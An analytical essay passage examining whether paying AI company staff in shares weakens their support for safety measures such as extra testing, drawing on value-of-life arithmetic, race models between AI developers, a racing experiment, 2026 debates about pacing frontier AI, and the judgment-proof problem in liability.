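The employee could sell their shares for $10 million today. The shares will be worth $12 million if things go well, and nothing after a firm-level disaster or extinction. Suppose the company is considering several months of extra testing. This would lower the value of the shares by 5%, but it would raise the chance that things go well from 80% to 82% and reduce the chance of extinction from 5% to 3%.

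Without the testing, the holder can expect 0.80 × $12m = $9.60m. With it, they can expect 0.82 × $11.4m, or about $9.35m. The testing therefore lowers the holder's expected wealth from the shares by about $252,000 and raises their chance of survival by two percentage points. A holder who cared only about money and their own life would favour the testing only if they valued survival at more than $12.6 million ($252,000 ÷ 0.02), on top of the money from the shares.

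Governments use a similar figure when they decide whether a crash barrier is worth building. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets it at $14.2 million. At that value, two percentage points of survival are worth $284,000, and the holder favours the testing by a margin of only $32,000. If the testing lowered the share value by 6%, the break-even would be about $17.5 million and the holder would oppose the testing.

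An employee who has already sold their shares has $10 million whatever happens to the share price. The testing makes them more likely to live to spend the money, so they readily favour the testing.

| | Expected money without testing | With testing | Break-even value of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept all the shares | $9.60m | $9.35m | $12.6m |
| Sold half | $9.55m | $9.52m | $1.3m |
| Sold everything | $9.50m | $9.70m | None |

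Selling half the shares lowers the break-even by about 90%, because the expected gain on the cash nearly cancels the expected loss on the remaining shares. An employee who has sold more than about 56% comes out ahead in money alone. Cashing out can therefore strengthen support for measures against extinction. Critics of early sales usually fear the opposite, which makes more sense when a hidden flaw threatens only the firm.

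A lock-up keeps an employee near the top row of the table. An employee who sold 10% of their shares, the most that Anthropic's staff could sell on the first trading day, would still have a break-even of about $10.3 million. The sale date matters here only because it determines how much the employee still owns when the company makes its decision.

When a shareholder sells, the buyer bears the cost of the testing and may press the company to move faster. But an Anthropic founder who sold would keep the voting power of the founders' special share and lose a reason to resist that cost.

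Few people who still work at an AI company have sold all their shares. They usually have some that haven't vested, and they may receive more. Carlsmith noted that cash pay can bias people too, since an employee may keep quiet to protect a salary.

### How much risk faster growth is worth

The dollar comparison makes less sense for very large stakes. For a founder with $20 billion of shares, the break-even is about $25 billion, yet losing 5% of that $20 billion would barely change how the founder lives. To compare money with survival for people this rich, we need to know how quickly extra money stops making life better.

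The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, built a model around that question. Running an advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by a rate *g* each year, but each year also brings a chance *δ* that it kills everyone. After *T* years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(*gT*) and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−*δT*). The best policy is to run the AI until:

*v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) / (*u*′(*c*) × *c*) = *g*/*δ*

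Here *c* is a person's yearly consumption, *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction they get from it, and *u*′(*c*) is the extra satisfaction from one more dollar. So *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones valued a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and put yearly consumption at about $40,000, so *v* is about 6. If the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, *g*/*δ* is 10. Running the AI is then worthwhile until people are rich enough for *v* to reach 10.

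The time that takes depends on risk aversion, which Jones wrote as *γ*. When *γ* is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. Economists call this log utility because *v* rises with the natural logarithm of consumption. Consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, to raise *v* by 4. That takes 40 years, during which the chance of extinction adds up to about one in three.

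When *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much satisfaction as the one before, and *v* rises much faster. People should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. When *γ* is 3, they should stop after 2.4 years, when they have taken a 2% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is below today's value of a year of life, so nobody should run the AI.

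Jones chose the growth and risk figures for illustration. The model is written from the viewpoint of society as a whole, but population size cancels out of the formula because everyone gets the same growth and runs the same risk. A selfish person with average consumption would therefore choose the same stopping point.

Richer people should stop sooner, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. Suppose the employee spreads the $12 million over forty years, giving $300,000 a year, or 7.5 times Jones's average. With log utility, *v* is about 8, and the employee would run the AI for about 20 years and accept an 18% risk, roughly half what the average person would accept. With *γ* at 2, *v* is above 50 and the employee wouldn't run it at all.

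The same reasoning supports the testing much more clearly than the dollar comparison did. The official value of a life is an average over people who mostly have far less than $12 million. If the shares pay for all of the employee's spending and utility is logarithmic, the testing is worthwhile if *v* is above about 2.1, and the employee's *v* is about 8. Even someone who kept every share should want the testing for selfish reasons.

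Owning shares matters more when safety would greatly reduce their value. Suppose the only way to remove the whole 5% risk of extinction is a long pause that halves the value of the shares. With log utility, the holder would need a *v* of nearly 12 to support the pause, and so would oppose it. If *γ* is 2, the holder would support it comfortably. Someone who had sold their shares would support it in either case. So the effect of share ownership depends a good deal on how much people mind losing half of a large fortune, and economists don't agree on the value of *γ*.

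People in AI companies may also tolerate more risk than the average person. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, a 2024 article about the model that Stanford's business school published and the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research republished, Jones worried that entrepreneurs who are very tolerant of risk may take gambles that most people would refuse. The article also recalled Sam Altman's remark in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. In slides for a November 2025 talk, Jones (2025) put the one-in-three result next to the question "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?" This is a guess about entrepreneurs' temperament, which they may have had before they owned any shares.

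Shareholders also stand to gain more from success than the public does. In Chen's model, if people survive a singularity, a smaller share of total consumption goes to ordinary households and a larger share to the owners of private AI businesses, who hold founders' stakes and pre-listing shares. An owner's *g* can therefore be higher than the public's.

This can tempt even cautious people. With *γ* at 2 and a 1% yearly risk, the employee with a *v* of about 51 would accept another year of risk if their wealth grew by more than about 51% in that year. Shares in a fast-growing AI company could rise that quickly for a while. But *v* would rise with the employee's wealth, so the temptation would fade as the shares paid off. On this account, the person with the strongest selfish reason to gamble is someone who isn't rich yet but expects success to make them rich. Founders with billions have much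 less reason, unless they want the money for something other than their own comfort, such as power or standing among other founders, which may lose its appeal more slowly.

### Longer lives

Jones's second model adds longer life, which wealth alone can't provide. AI might cure diseases and halve the yearly risk of death from 1% to 0.5%, which would raise life expectancy from 100 years to 200. In this version people take the whole risk of extinction at once, when they adopt the AI. The table shows the largest risk worth taking.

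| *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a little more risk than 10% growth does, because satisfaction from consumption has an upper limit. Longer lives make a much bigger difference, because a second century of life is worth a great deal even to someone who already has all the money they can use.

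An employee doesn't need shares to benefit from a cure for cancer. Someone who sold all their shares in November might still want to take a large risk of extinction for a longer life, particularly if they are old or ill, and paying them in cash instead of shares wouldn't change that. But the hope of a longer life is a weak argument against a short delay. With Jones's figures, waiting a year for the longer lives would lower each person's chance of survival by about half a percentage point, while the extra testing would raise it by two points.

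### Costs that fall on other people

So far the employee has counted only their own life. The testing would also protect everyone else, which a purely selfish person would ignore. Economists use the word "externality" for harm that a decision causes to people other than the one making it. Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts page on incentives to create dangerous AI, argued that most of the harm from extinction is an externality, so someone who risks it for private gain will take more risk than is good for society.

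Shareholders' losses from a safety measure could be much smaller than the amount worth spending to reduce AI risk. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) reasoned that if a life is worth about $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. In most of the cases Jones modelled, this justified spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI, even with no weight on future generations. For the United States, 1% of GDP is roughly $300 billion a year. A measure that took 5% off Anthropic's valuation at its listing would have cost all its shareholders together about $55 billion, once. The people who have to approve such a measure might not welcome it, even if it were well worth the money for the country.

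Caring about humanity may not be enough to stop someone from taking the gamble. Grace described a person deciding whether to deploy the largest model yet built. They believe that some model will eventually be dangerous, but they put the chance that it is this one at only 1%. Calling off the project would badly damage their career. They value humanity's future highly, but not enough for a 1% chance of losing it to outweigh that damage. As in the testing example, the threshold is the loss divided by the reduction in risk, so they should call off the project only if they value humanity's future at more than a hundred times what they would lose.

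Customers can face the same choice on a smaller scale. In another of Grace's examples, someone can hire an AI lawyer for $100 or a human one for $10,000. They believe that such AI systems are slowly taking control away from people, and they dislike this. But their own purchase would add so little to the problem that they choose the AI. Nobody in this example owns any shares, so removing equity would not remove the incentive.

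The selfish case for caution is even weaker if extinction would come decades from now. Suppose the employee is 45 and expects to live to 85, and extinction, if it happens, is thirty years away. The shares then pay out before extinction, so testing costs the holder money in that outcome too, and the average loss rises from $252,000 to about $510,000. In return, testing raises the holder's chance of living the last ten years by two percentage points. To justify the loss, the holder would need to value those years at $25.5 million. If the official value of a life is spread evenly over forty years, ten years are worth about $3.6 million. With log utility and $300,000 a year to spend, they are worth about $24 million, which is still slightly too little.

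An employee who has sold their shares loses no money from the testing and may gain ten years of life, so they should still favour it. Whether an employee holds or sells therefore matters more for a slow catastrophe than for a sudden one. Grace expected slow catastrophes to be common, with decades between the decisions and the harm. Concern for children or strangers could still persuade a shareholder to favour testing, but their own survival would give them little reason to.

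### Paying evaluators in cash

*Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a short forum post from 2024, proposed that AI companies avoid giving shares to the people who judge whether their models are safe to build and release. It pointed out that these companies pay nearly all their staff, including those evaluators, largely in equity. A company's shares would probably fall if it stopped building and releasing models, so anyone who warns that a model is unsafe risks losing a lot of money.

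Paying risk evaluators in cash instead of equity seems affordable. One reader estimated that AI companies paid mid-level engineers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, so replacing the equity of a thousand of them would take an extra $600 million a year in cash. But only a small fraction of staff evaluate risks. Replacing the equity of a fifty-person team at those rates would take about $28 million a year, which is tiny compared with the $91.6 billion that Anthropic raised in its listing. Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder, because the chief executive and the board can overrule a safety team, and leaders tend to own the most shares.

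Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, said the best objection he knew of was that evaluators with shares lose money when they ask the company to stop a release, so colleagues can take the request as a sign of sincerity. Staff may also see evaluators who are paid like everyone else as less like outsiders, and so be more willing to listen to them.

In an invented example, the company builds 100 models, ten of them dangerous. An evaluator paid in cash raises the alarm about nine of the dangerous models and nine harmless ones, so half of the alarms are right. An evaluator with shares keeps quiet in doubtful cases, and raises the alarm about six dangerous models and two harmless ones. Three-quarters of that evaluator's alarms are right, so colleagues have good reason to take them more seriously. But the company releases four dangerous models without a warning instead of one. The evaluator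 with shares might be the better choice for a product that could at worst annoy its customers, but when a product could kill everyone, a missed warning is far worse than a needless delay.

Another reader replied to Greenblatt that the company should respond to a warning by following rules set in advance, regardless of how loyal the evaluator seems or how much the warning cost them. A company that doesn't, the reader argued, is managing its risks badly. Greenblatt agreed but didn't expect AI companies to work that way. He also didn't fully endorse the objection he had described, and he concluded that companies should pay risk evaluators in cash.

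Readers suggested two other schemes. One was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and made the world much better. The holder could be patient if any company's success triggered the payment, but would still lose when the employer slowed down if only the employer's success counted. The other scheme was to pay evaluators nothing until they turned out to be right, and then award them a huge prize. This would exclude people who need a salary, and an evaluator who correctly predicted extinction could never collect the prize.

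The argument resumed in November 2025 in the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, after Carlsmith announced a plan to accept shares. Drake Thomas, who works on training Anthropic's models and owns shares in the company, replied that equity hardly affects such decisions. Thomas had argued inside the company for steps that would cost it money, and couldn't remember thinking about the shares while doing so. To Thomas, friends, colleagues and the wish to keep a respected job seemed much stronger sources of bias.

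A critic answered that people often don't notice what influences them. Thomas accepted that outsiders had reason to be doubtful, but still thought the share price contributed only a "tiny tiny fraction" of the bias. Self-reports like this are weak evidence, because an employee unknowingly influenced by money would give the same answer. But the critic had no direct evidence of influence either, and nobody in the exchange could point to a comparison of safety decisions by staff with shares and similar staff without them.

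Thomas has made a legally binding pledge to give half of the equity to charity and expects to give away most of the rest. Anthropic matches donations from relatively early employees three to one, on up to half of their equity, and donations from later employees one to one, on up to a quarter. If an early employee with $12 million in shares pledged half of them, charities would receive $24 million, including the match. A 5% fall in the share price would then cost the charities $1.2 million and the employee $300,000.

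Giving money away therefore doesn't end an employee's interest in the share price. It might even make that interest last longer, since a charity can usually put another million to good use after a rich person has little left to buy. Thomas acknowledged this bias but argued that nearly all of it comes from colleagues' shares. Those colleagues will give much more than Thomas to similar causes, so Thomas would want the company to succeed even without owning any shares. If that is right, paying one evaluator in cash instead of shares won't remove the bias if the evaluator has the same charitable aims as colleagues who own billions in stock.

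A donor who cares about strangers should also care whether they survive. If the extra testing lowers the risk of extinction by two points, it saves 160 million lives on average, and the harm from giving less to charity can't outweigh that. Sincere donors are more likely to make the mistake of persuading themselves that the testing would achieve much less, or that the company's success is good for safety.

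Participants in the same thread reached a reasonable compromise on signalling. People outside the company can't easily tell what is in its interest, and many suspect that talk of extinction is a sales technique, so they take a warning more seriously if the speaker owns no shares. Inside the company, someone who stands to lose as much as their colleagues may be more persuasive. This suggests that employees who speak publicly about risk have more reason to give up their shares than those who argue with managers in private.

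### A resignation before vesting

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had been there for four months, and his first shares would have vested after six, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. Other researchers had left AI companies over safety, but usually after years of work and presumably with vested shares.

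Giving up the shares probably made the warning more believable, which fits Greenblatt's point about costly signals. It also shows that the prospect of equity doesn't silence everyone, but it tells us very little about how shares affect most employees. An employee who keeps quiet to protect their shares doesn't make the news, so we can't tell from resignations how many people stay quiet for that reason. Also, the shares Coxon gave up weren't yet his, and he had been in the job only a short time. Someone with four years of vested shares could resign and keep them, although a public warning might lower their value.

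Coxon also did not have to choose between the share price and a particular safety measure. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried that pressure to race would lead it to do so later. He still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and those could lose value if the whole industry slowed down.

According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, responded that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger stayed, so two people with similar views of the danger made opposite choices about working there. Money may have influenced their choices, but so may different judgements about where each could do the most good.

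## The view that competition matters more than pay

According to The State of AI, Coxon thought Anthropic's safety work was sincere but hard to protect while competitors were moving. A stronger version of this view is that people at AI companies accept a risk of extinction mainly because they expect a rival to take it anyway. If so, paying staff in shares rather than cash would make little difference.

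### A race with a shared catastrophe

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models such a race between two players, with the United States and China as the main example. Each is developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any mental work a human can. The first to deploy it is the leader, and the other is the follower.

The leader pays a cost *I* to deploy. With probability *π* the AGI does what its makers intended and is worth *V*, of which the follower gets a share *S* and the leader keeps the rest. Tan expected *S* to be close to zero, because the first AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else. If the AGI doesn't work as intended, it causes a catastrophe that costs each player *D*, a sum of money standing for everything they would lose. The average payoffs are:

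leader = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

follower = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The catastrophe term, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player subtracts one from the other to decide whether to go first. Going first is better whenever *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however bad the catastrophe would be.

Suppose the AGI would be worth $50 billion, deploying it costs $10 billion, the chance of success is 80% and the follower gets nothing.

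| | Catastrophe costs each player $200bn | Catastrophe costs each player $400bn |
|---|---|---|
| Go first | −$10bn | −$50bn |
| Go second | −$40bn | −$80bn |
| Advantage of going first | $30bn | $30bn |

Both players would be better off if neither deployed, which would leave each with zero. But each prefers losing $10 billion to losing $40 billion, so both try to go first. Tan called the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". With a $200 billion catastrophe, it runs from $12.5 billion, where going first starts to beat going second, to $62.5 billion, where the leader breaks even. Doubling the cost of the catastrophe raises the upper end to $112.5 billion but doesn't change the lower end.

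Extinction drops out of the choice between two moves in a race, as it does out of the choice between holding and selling equity. In the race, this is because the catastrophe would harm the player who moved second just as much. That holds only if the rival will in fact deploy, at the same time and with the same chance of failure.

Waiting would be valuable if both players did it. In the model, the chance of success after *τ* years of safety research is 1 − e^(−*λτ*), where *λ* is how fast researchers learn. If *λ* is 0.4, the chance is about 80% after four years and 91% after six. The two extra years would cut the players' combined expected loss from about $50 billion to about $1 billion. A player who waits alone gets none of this, because the rival deploys in year four.

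Players can have a reason to race even when they expect no profit. Suppose a player thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of success but its rival's has only 70%. Going second now costs $60 billion on average, so the player would rather go first even if the AGI were worth nothing and deploying it meant an expected loss of $50 billion. Tan called this extra motive the "saviour premium". It doesn't depend on owning shares, and it grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people most afraid of AI may be the keenest to build it first.

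### Making the leader pay, or share

One of Tan's two proposals for changing the payoffs is a private liability that only the leader would owe. If the liability is twice *D*, or $400 billion in the example, the leader has to weigh both players' losses and won't deploy until the AGI is worth $112.5 billion, which is also the value at which deployment breaks even for the two players together. Tan acknowledged that nobody could put up twice the cost of global ruin, but argued that a smaller liability would still help, especially against survivable catastrophes.

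No court could collect the money after an extinction, so the leader would have to deposit it beforehand. The leader would lose the deposit by deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. Under the formula, the leader owes the liability only if the AGI fails. That is no deterrent if failure means extinction, since nobody would live to miss the money. The certificate rule works better because the leader also loses the deposit when everyone survives. In the example, a deposit of $100 billion would be enough. The owners have an 80% chance of living to miss it, so the average cost is $80 billion, the same as a 20% chance of owing $400 billion.

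The other remedy is to share the prize. The share that the follower needs is:

*S*\* = (1 − *π*)*D* / (*I* + 2(1 − *π*)*D*)

This comes to about 44% in the example. At 50%, nobody gains from going first, whatever the AGI is worth. Tan suggested using a windfall clause, a promise made in advance to share extreme profits from AI. But the model assumes a winner powerful enough to dominate its rival in every domain, and such a winner could refuse to pay.

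### When restraint can last

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reached a more hopeful result in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to get AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer an expected harm *c*.

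Suppose *A* is $100 billion, *B* is $20 billion, *x* is 20% and *c* is $40 billion. The table shows what one country can expect.

| | Rival holds back | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | $60bn | −$4bn |
| Accelerate | $44bn | $20bn |

If the rival holds back, this country should too. In general, mutual restraint is stable when (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is less than *c*. The left side is what a country gains on average by accelerating alone, which is $24 billion here. If the expected harm were only $10 billion, a country would gain $74 billion by accelerating alone, and mutual restraint would no longer be stable.

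In the right-hand column, accelerating is better by $24 billion whatever the harm is, because the harm happens either way. So mutual acceleration is also stable, a result both models share. They differ over whether the rival might still hold back. Abraham and colleagues described countries choosing a pace before the race starts, and nobody suffers the harm if both show restraint. Tan described a race already under way, in which the rival deploys by default.

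If the rival in the first example might not deploy when this player waits, a worse catastrophe does give the player a reason to wait. Deploying costs the player $10 billion on average, and waiting costs $40 billion multiplied by the chance that the rival deploys, so waiting is better if that chance is below 25%. If the catastrophe would cost each player $400 billion, waiting is better at any chance below about 63%, and at $1 trillion, at any chance below 85%.

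A country still needs a way to verify what its rival is doing, which Abraham and colleagues emphasize. They also studied a version of their model in which countries repeatedly choose a pace until AGI arrives. Cooperation is easier when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, because there is then time for a country that cheats to suffer the consequences. This suggests that agreements will be hardest to keep when AGI is close, which is also when they matter most. Another model, by Roussel and colleagues, also found conditions under which a moratorium would serve a state's own interest, according to *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven.

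All this work is mainly about countries. Unlike rival states, companies in one country can ask their government to impose binding rules on all of them at once.

### How people behaved in a small race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) matched people recruited online in pairs to race each other, and analysed the choices of 338 participants. Each participant played a company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of experimental currency.

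Unsafe choices also raised the player's own risk of a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The risk rose in proportion to the fraction of rounds in which they chose Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback.

The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict their choices, but it didn't. They added the 10% group after seeing that people behaved differently from their original model.

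The rules may partly explain the first failure. In a nine-round race against someone who always played Safe, a single Unsafe move would win the prize. That move would carry a 10% risk of a setback in the 90% group and about a 7% risk in the 60% group, so a player who wanted to go just fast enough to win faced almost the same choice in both groups.

The clearest other pattern Fernández Domingos and Han found was that people copied their rivals. In one of the simpler regressions, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. People who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

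The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the fullest regression, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but only after both players had chosen Safe, and the result was barely significant. A simpler regression pointed weakly in the opposite direction. The researchers had not predicted these exploratory findings and warned against reading them as cause and effect.

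The experiment also doesn't show whether competition matters more than pay, because every participant had a rival and competed for the same prize. The stakes were small, and the setback could affect only the winner. That makes it more like a disaster at one firm than an extinction, which would kill the loser of an AI race along with the winner. A closer test of the race model would let one player's failure wipe out both players' earnings, and a test of pay would vary how much of the prize each player could keep.

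### Slowing down only together

In 2026, AI company leaders spoke much as the race models would predict. Anthropic removed a commitment to pause from its safety policy in February, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it no longer made sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but that a slowdown needed coordination, first among companies in democracies and then between governments. He thought a coordinated slowdown could allow more time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". According to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI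 and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed within hours.

Until someone writes the rules, a company gives up little by agreeing to slow down if everyone else does. A company in the lead might also want a slowdown for selfish reasons. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to list its shares. 锦缎 (2026), in *阿莫迪的响指*, offered two explanations for why racers would ask for a speed limit: there is a cliff ahead, or the leaders want to make their lead permanent. 锦缎's bleakest guess was that both are true.

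By November the proposals were more specific. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a general pause but proposed legal speed limits on using AI to build better AI. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. Even occasional sacrifices show that competition doesn't settle every decision. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international deal.

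Amodei conceded that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and Mowshowitz took this to mean that Anthropic's racing leads others to race. If that is right, a company that held back would slow its rivals at least a little, so the size of the catastrophe would matter to its decision again.

### Can shares and competition be separated?

Losing ground to rivals also lowers the share price. Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its standards, after a period when its models had compared less well with rivals'. Its expected valuation on prediction markets fell by about 4%, which would take $800 million off a founder's $20 billion stake. In Mowshowitz's reading of the registration statement, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it succeeded in using AI to build better AI. A founder who resisted that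 plan on safety grounds would be opposing what the company presents as the basis of its future value.

The two pressures combine for the employee who had to value survival at $12.6 million to support extra testing. Suppose that figure applies when every company does the testing. If only the employee's company does it, customers leave for its rivals and its shares lose 20% instead of 5%. The risk falls by half a percentage point instead of two, because the rivals carry on as before. The employee would then have to value survival at about $374 million to support the testing. An employee who had sold every share would gain from the testing in both cases.

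Competition therefore makes caution much more expensive for people who own shares. If they owned none, competition would still discourage caution, but less strongly. An employee paid only in cash may still believe that a less careful rival will win, and half a percentage point of risk is easy to dismiss. Owning shares could also affect that belief, since people with a fortune in one company have a reason to think it is the safest one. Nobody has measured how large this effect is.

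An employee could also spread their stake by swapping half of their shares for a rival's. They would then lose much less if the rival won, which is a personal form of prize-sharing. They would still lose money if the whole industry slowed down, so the swap would weaken their reason to race a competitor without giving them a reason to support a general slowdown. Until a lock-up ends, the employee cannot make this swap, and their fortune depends on one company winning.

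## When selling early does spare the holder a loss

If a company fails while the rest of the world carries on, an employee whose whole fortune is in that company loses heavily, but a colleague who sold beforehand loses little or nothing. Critics of early selling have a good case here, though its strength depends on the size of the disaster.

### From a lawsuit to the end of the world

Suppose an employee holds $10 million of shares in a company worth $1 trillion, slightly less than Anthropic at its listing. The company causes harm, and courts make it pay for as much of the damage as it can. Damage of $10 billion lowers the company's value by 1%, so the employee loses $100,000. Damage of $300 billion costs the employee $3 million, and damage of $1 trillion costs the full $10 million.

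If the damage reaches $10 trillion, about a third of what the American economy produces in a year, the employee still loses only $10 million, because limited liability means shareholders can lose only what they invested, however large the harm. The other $9 trillion of damage falls on the victims, or on whoever decides to help them.

A disaster that large would probably hurt the rest of the economy too. If other assets lost 20% of their value, a colleague who had sold for $10 million would still be $8 million ahead of the employee who kept the shares.

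| Disaster | Fall in other assets | Kept the shares | Sold early | Seller is ahead by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn of damage | None | $9.9m | $10m | $0.1m |
| $300bn of damage | None | $7m | $10m | $3m |
| $1tn of damage | None | $0 | $10m | $10m |
| $10tn of damage | None | $0 | $10m | $10m |
| $10tn of damage | 20% | $0 | $8m | $8m |
| A worse catastrophe | 60% | $0 | $4m | $4m |
| Extinction | 100% | $0 | $0 | $0 |

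The benefit of selling early rises with the size of the disaster, levels off once the shares are worthless, and falls to zero as everything else loses its value. The formula is:

benefit = *S* × *L* × (1 − *d*)

Here *S* is the amount the seller received, and *d* is the fraction of their value that the seller's new assets lose. *L* is the fraction of the shares' value lost on top of that general fall. In a firm-level disaster *d* is close to zero, so the benefit depends on *L*. Once *L* reaches one, only *d* can change the benefit.

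Selling early saves a holder little when the company faces an ordinary lawsuit. In 2025 a California judge gave preliminary approval to a settlement in which Anthropic would pay authors $1.5 billion, Semafor reported. That is about 0.14% of the company's value at its listing, or $14,000 for someone with a $10 million stake. Selling early saves the most money in a disaster that ruins the company but not the wider economy.

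Share prices don't track damage as closely as the table implies. A company pays nothing for harm that victims can't trace to it, and it can lose most of its customers over a scandal that injured few people.

### A measure that protects only the company

The employee in the earlier example can sell for $10 million today or keep shares that have an 80% chance of being worth $12 million. The company is considering a security review that would make it much harder for outsiders to steal customers' records. The review would lower the value of the shares by 5%. It would also move six percentage points of probability from the firm-level disaster to the good outcome, without changing the probability of extinction.

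With the review, an employee who keeps the shares can expect 0.86 × $11.4 million, or about $9.80 million, compared with $9.60 million without it, so the review is worth about $204,000 to them. An employee who has sold everything gains nothing from the review, because they have $10 million if the world survives, and the chance of that is 95% with or without the review.

The extra testing that lowered the risk of extinction showed the opposite pattern. The table gives the average change in each employee's money, not counting the value of staying alive.

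| | Security review | Extra testing against extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Kept all the shares | +$204,000 | −$252,000 |
| Sold half | +$102,000 | −$26,000 |
| Sold everything | $0 | +$200,000 |

A rule that stopped employees from selling would give them more reason to support the review and less reason to support the testing. People who want longer lock-ups for safety reasons usually have something like the review in mind.

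An employee who has already sold has no financial reason to oppose the review, but one who plans to sell next month might. If buyers know that the review will delay a product but don't know about the weakness it would fix, the share price falls by 5% and the employee gets $500,000 less. If buyers understood both the delay and the benefit of the fix, they would pay about 2% more for the shares, and the employee would want the review done before the sale.

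Even someone who can't sell for ten years won't support every worthwhile precaution. The holder breaks even only if the review raises the chance of the good outcome by at least 4.2 percentage points. If it raised the chance by only four points, the holder would lose $24,000 on average, and all the shareholders of a $1 trillion company would together lose about $2.4 billion. A disaster that bankrupted the company might leave customers with $200 billion of unrecoverable losses. Cutting the chance of such a disaster by four points would save customers $8 billion on average, more than three times what the shareholders would lose.

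### Harm larger than the company can pay for

The legal economist Steven Shavell studied this gap as the "judgment-proof problem". A person or company is judgment-proof if it can't pay for the full harm it causes, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) applies this idea to frontier AI companies. Trout works for an AI insurance company that might benefit from the compulsory insurance the paper recommends, though the company did not fund the research.

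A rich company can pay for most accidents, so the problem arises only in very large ones. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could spend $30 billion on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The precaution prevents $100 billion of harm on average. But the shareholders can lose at most $1 trillion, so the precaution saves them only $10 billion on average, and they would turn it down on financial grounds.

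The gap is far wider when many people die. At the US government's figure of $14.2 million per life, the 20 million deaths in the earlier example of an AI-assisted virus would come to $284 trillion. The full value of a $1 trillion company would cover about a third of 1% of that. The victims might get even less, because other creditors would also have claims. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion.

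Making employees hold their shares for longer doesn't solve this problem. Someone locked in for ten years with $10 million in shares would lose the same $10 million in a $1 trillion disaster as in a $10 trillion one. They have a financial reason to make such disasters less likely, but not to make them smaller.

Directors don't have to decide solely on shareholders' gains and losses. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and according to its *Form S-1* (2026), the law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. Its board could therefore approve the $30 billion precaution, though pressure from rivals and shareholders might keep it from doing so.

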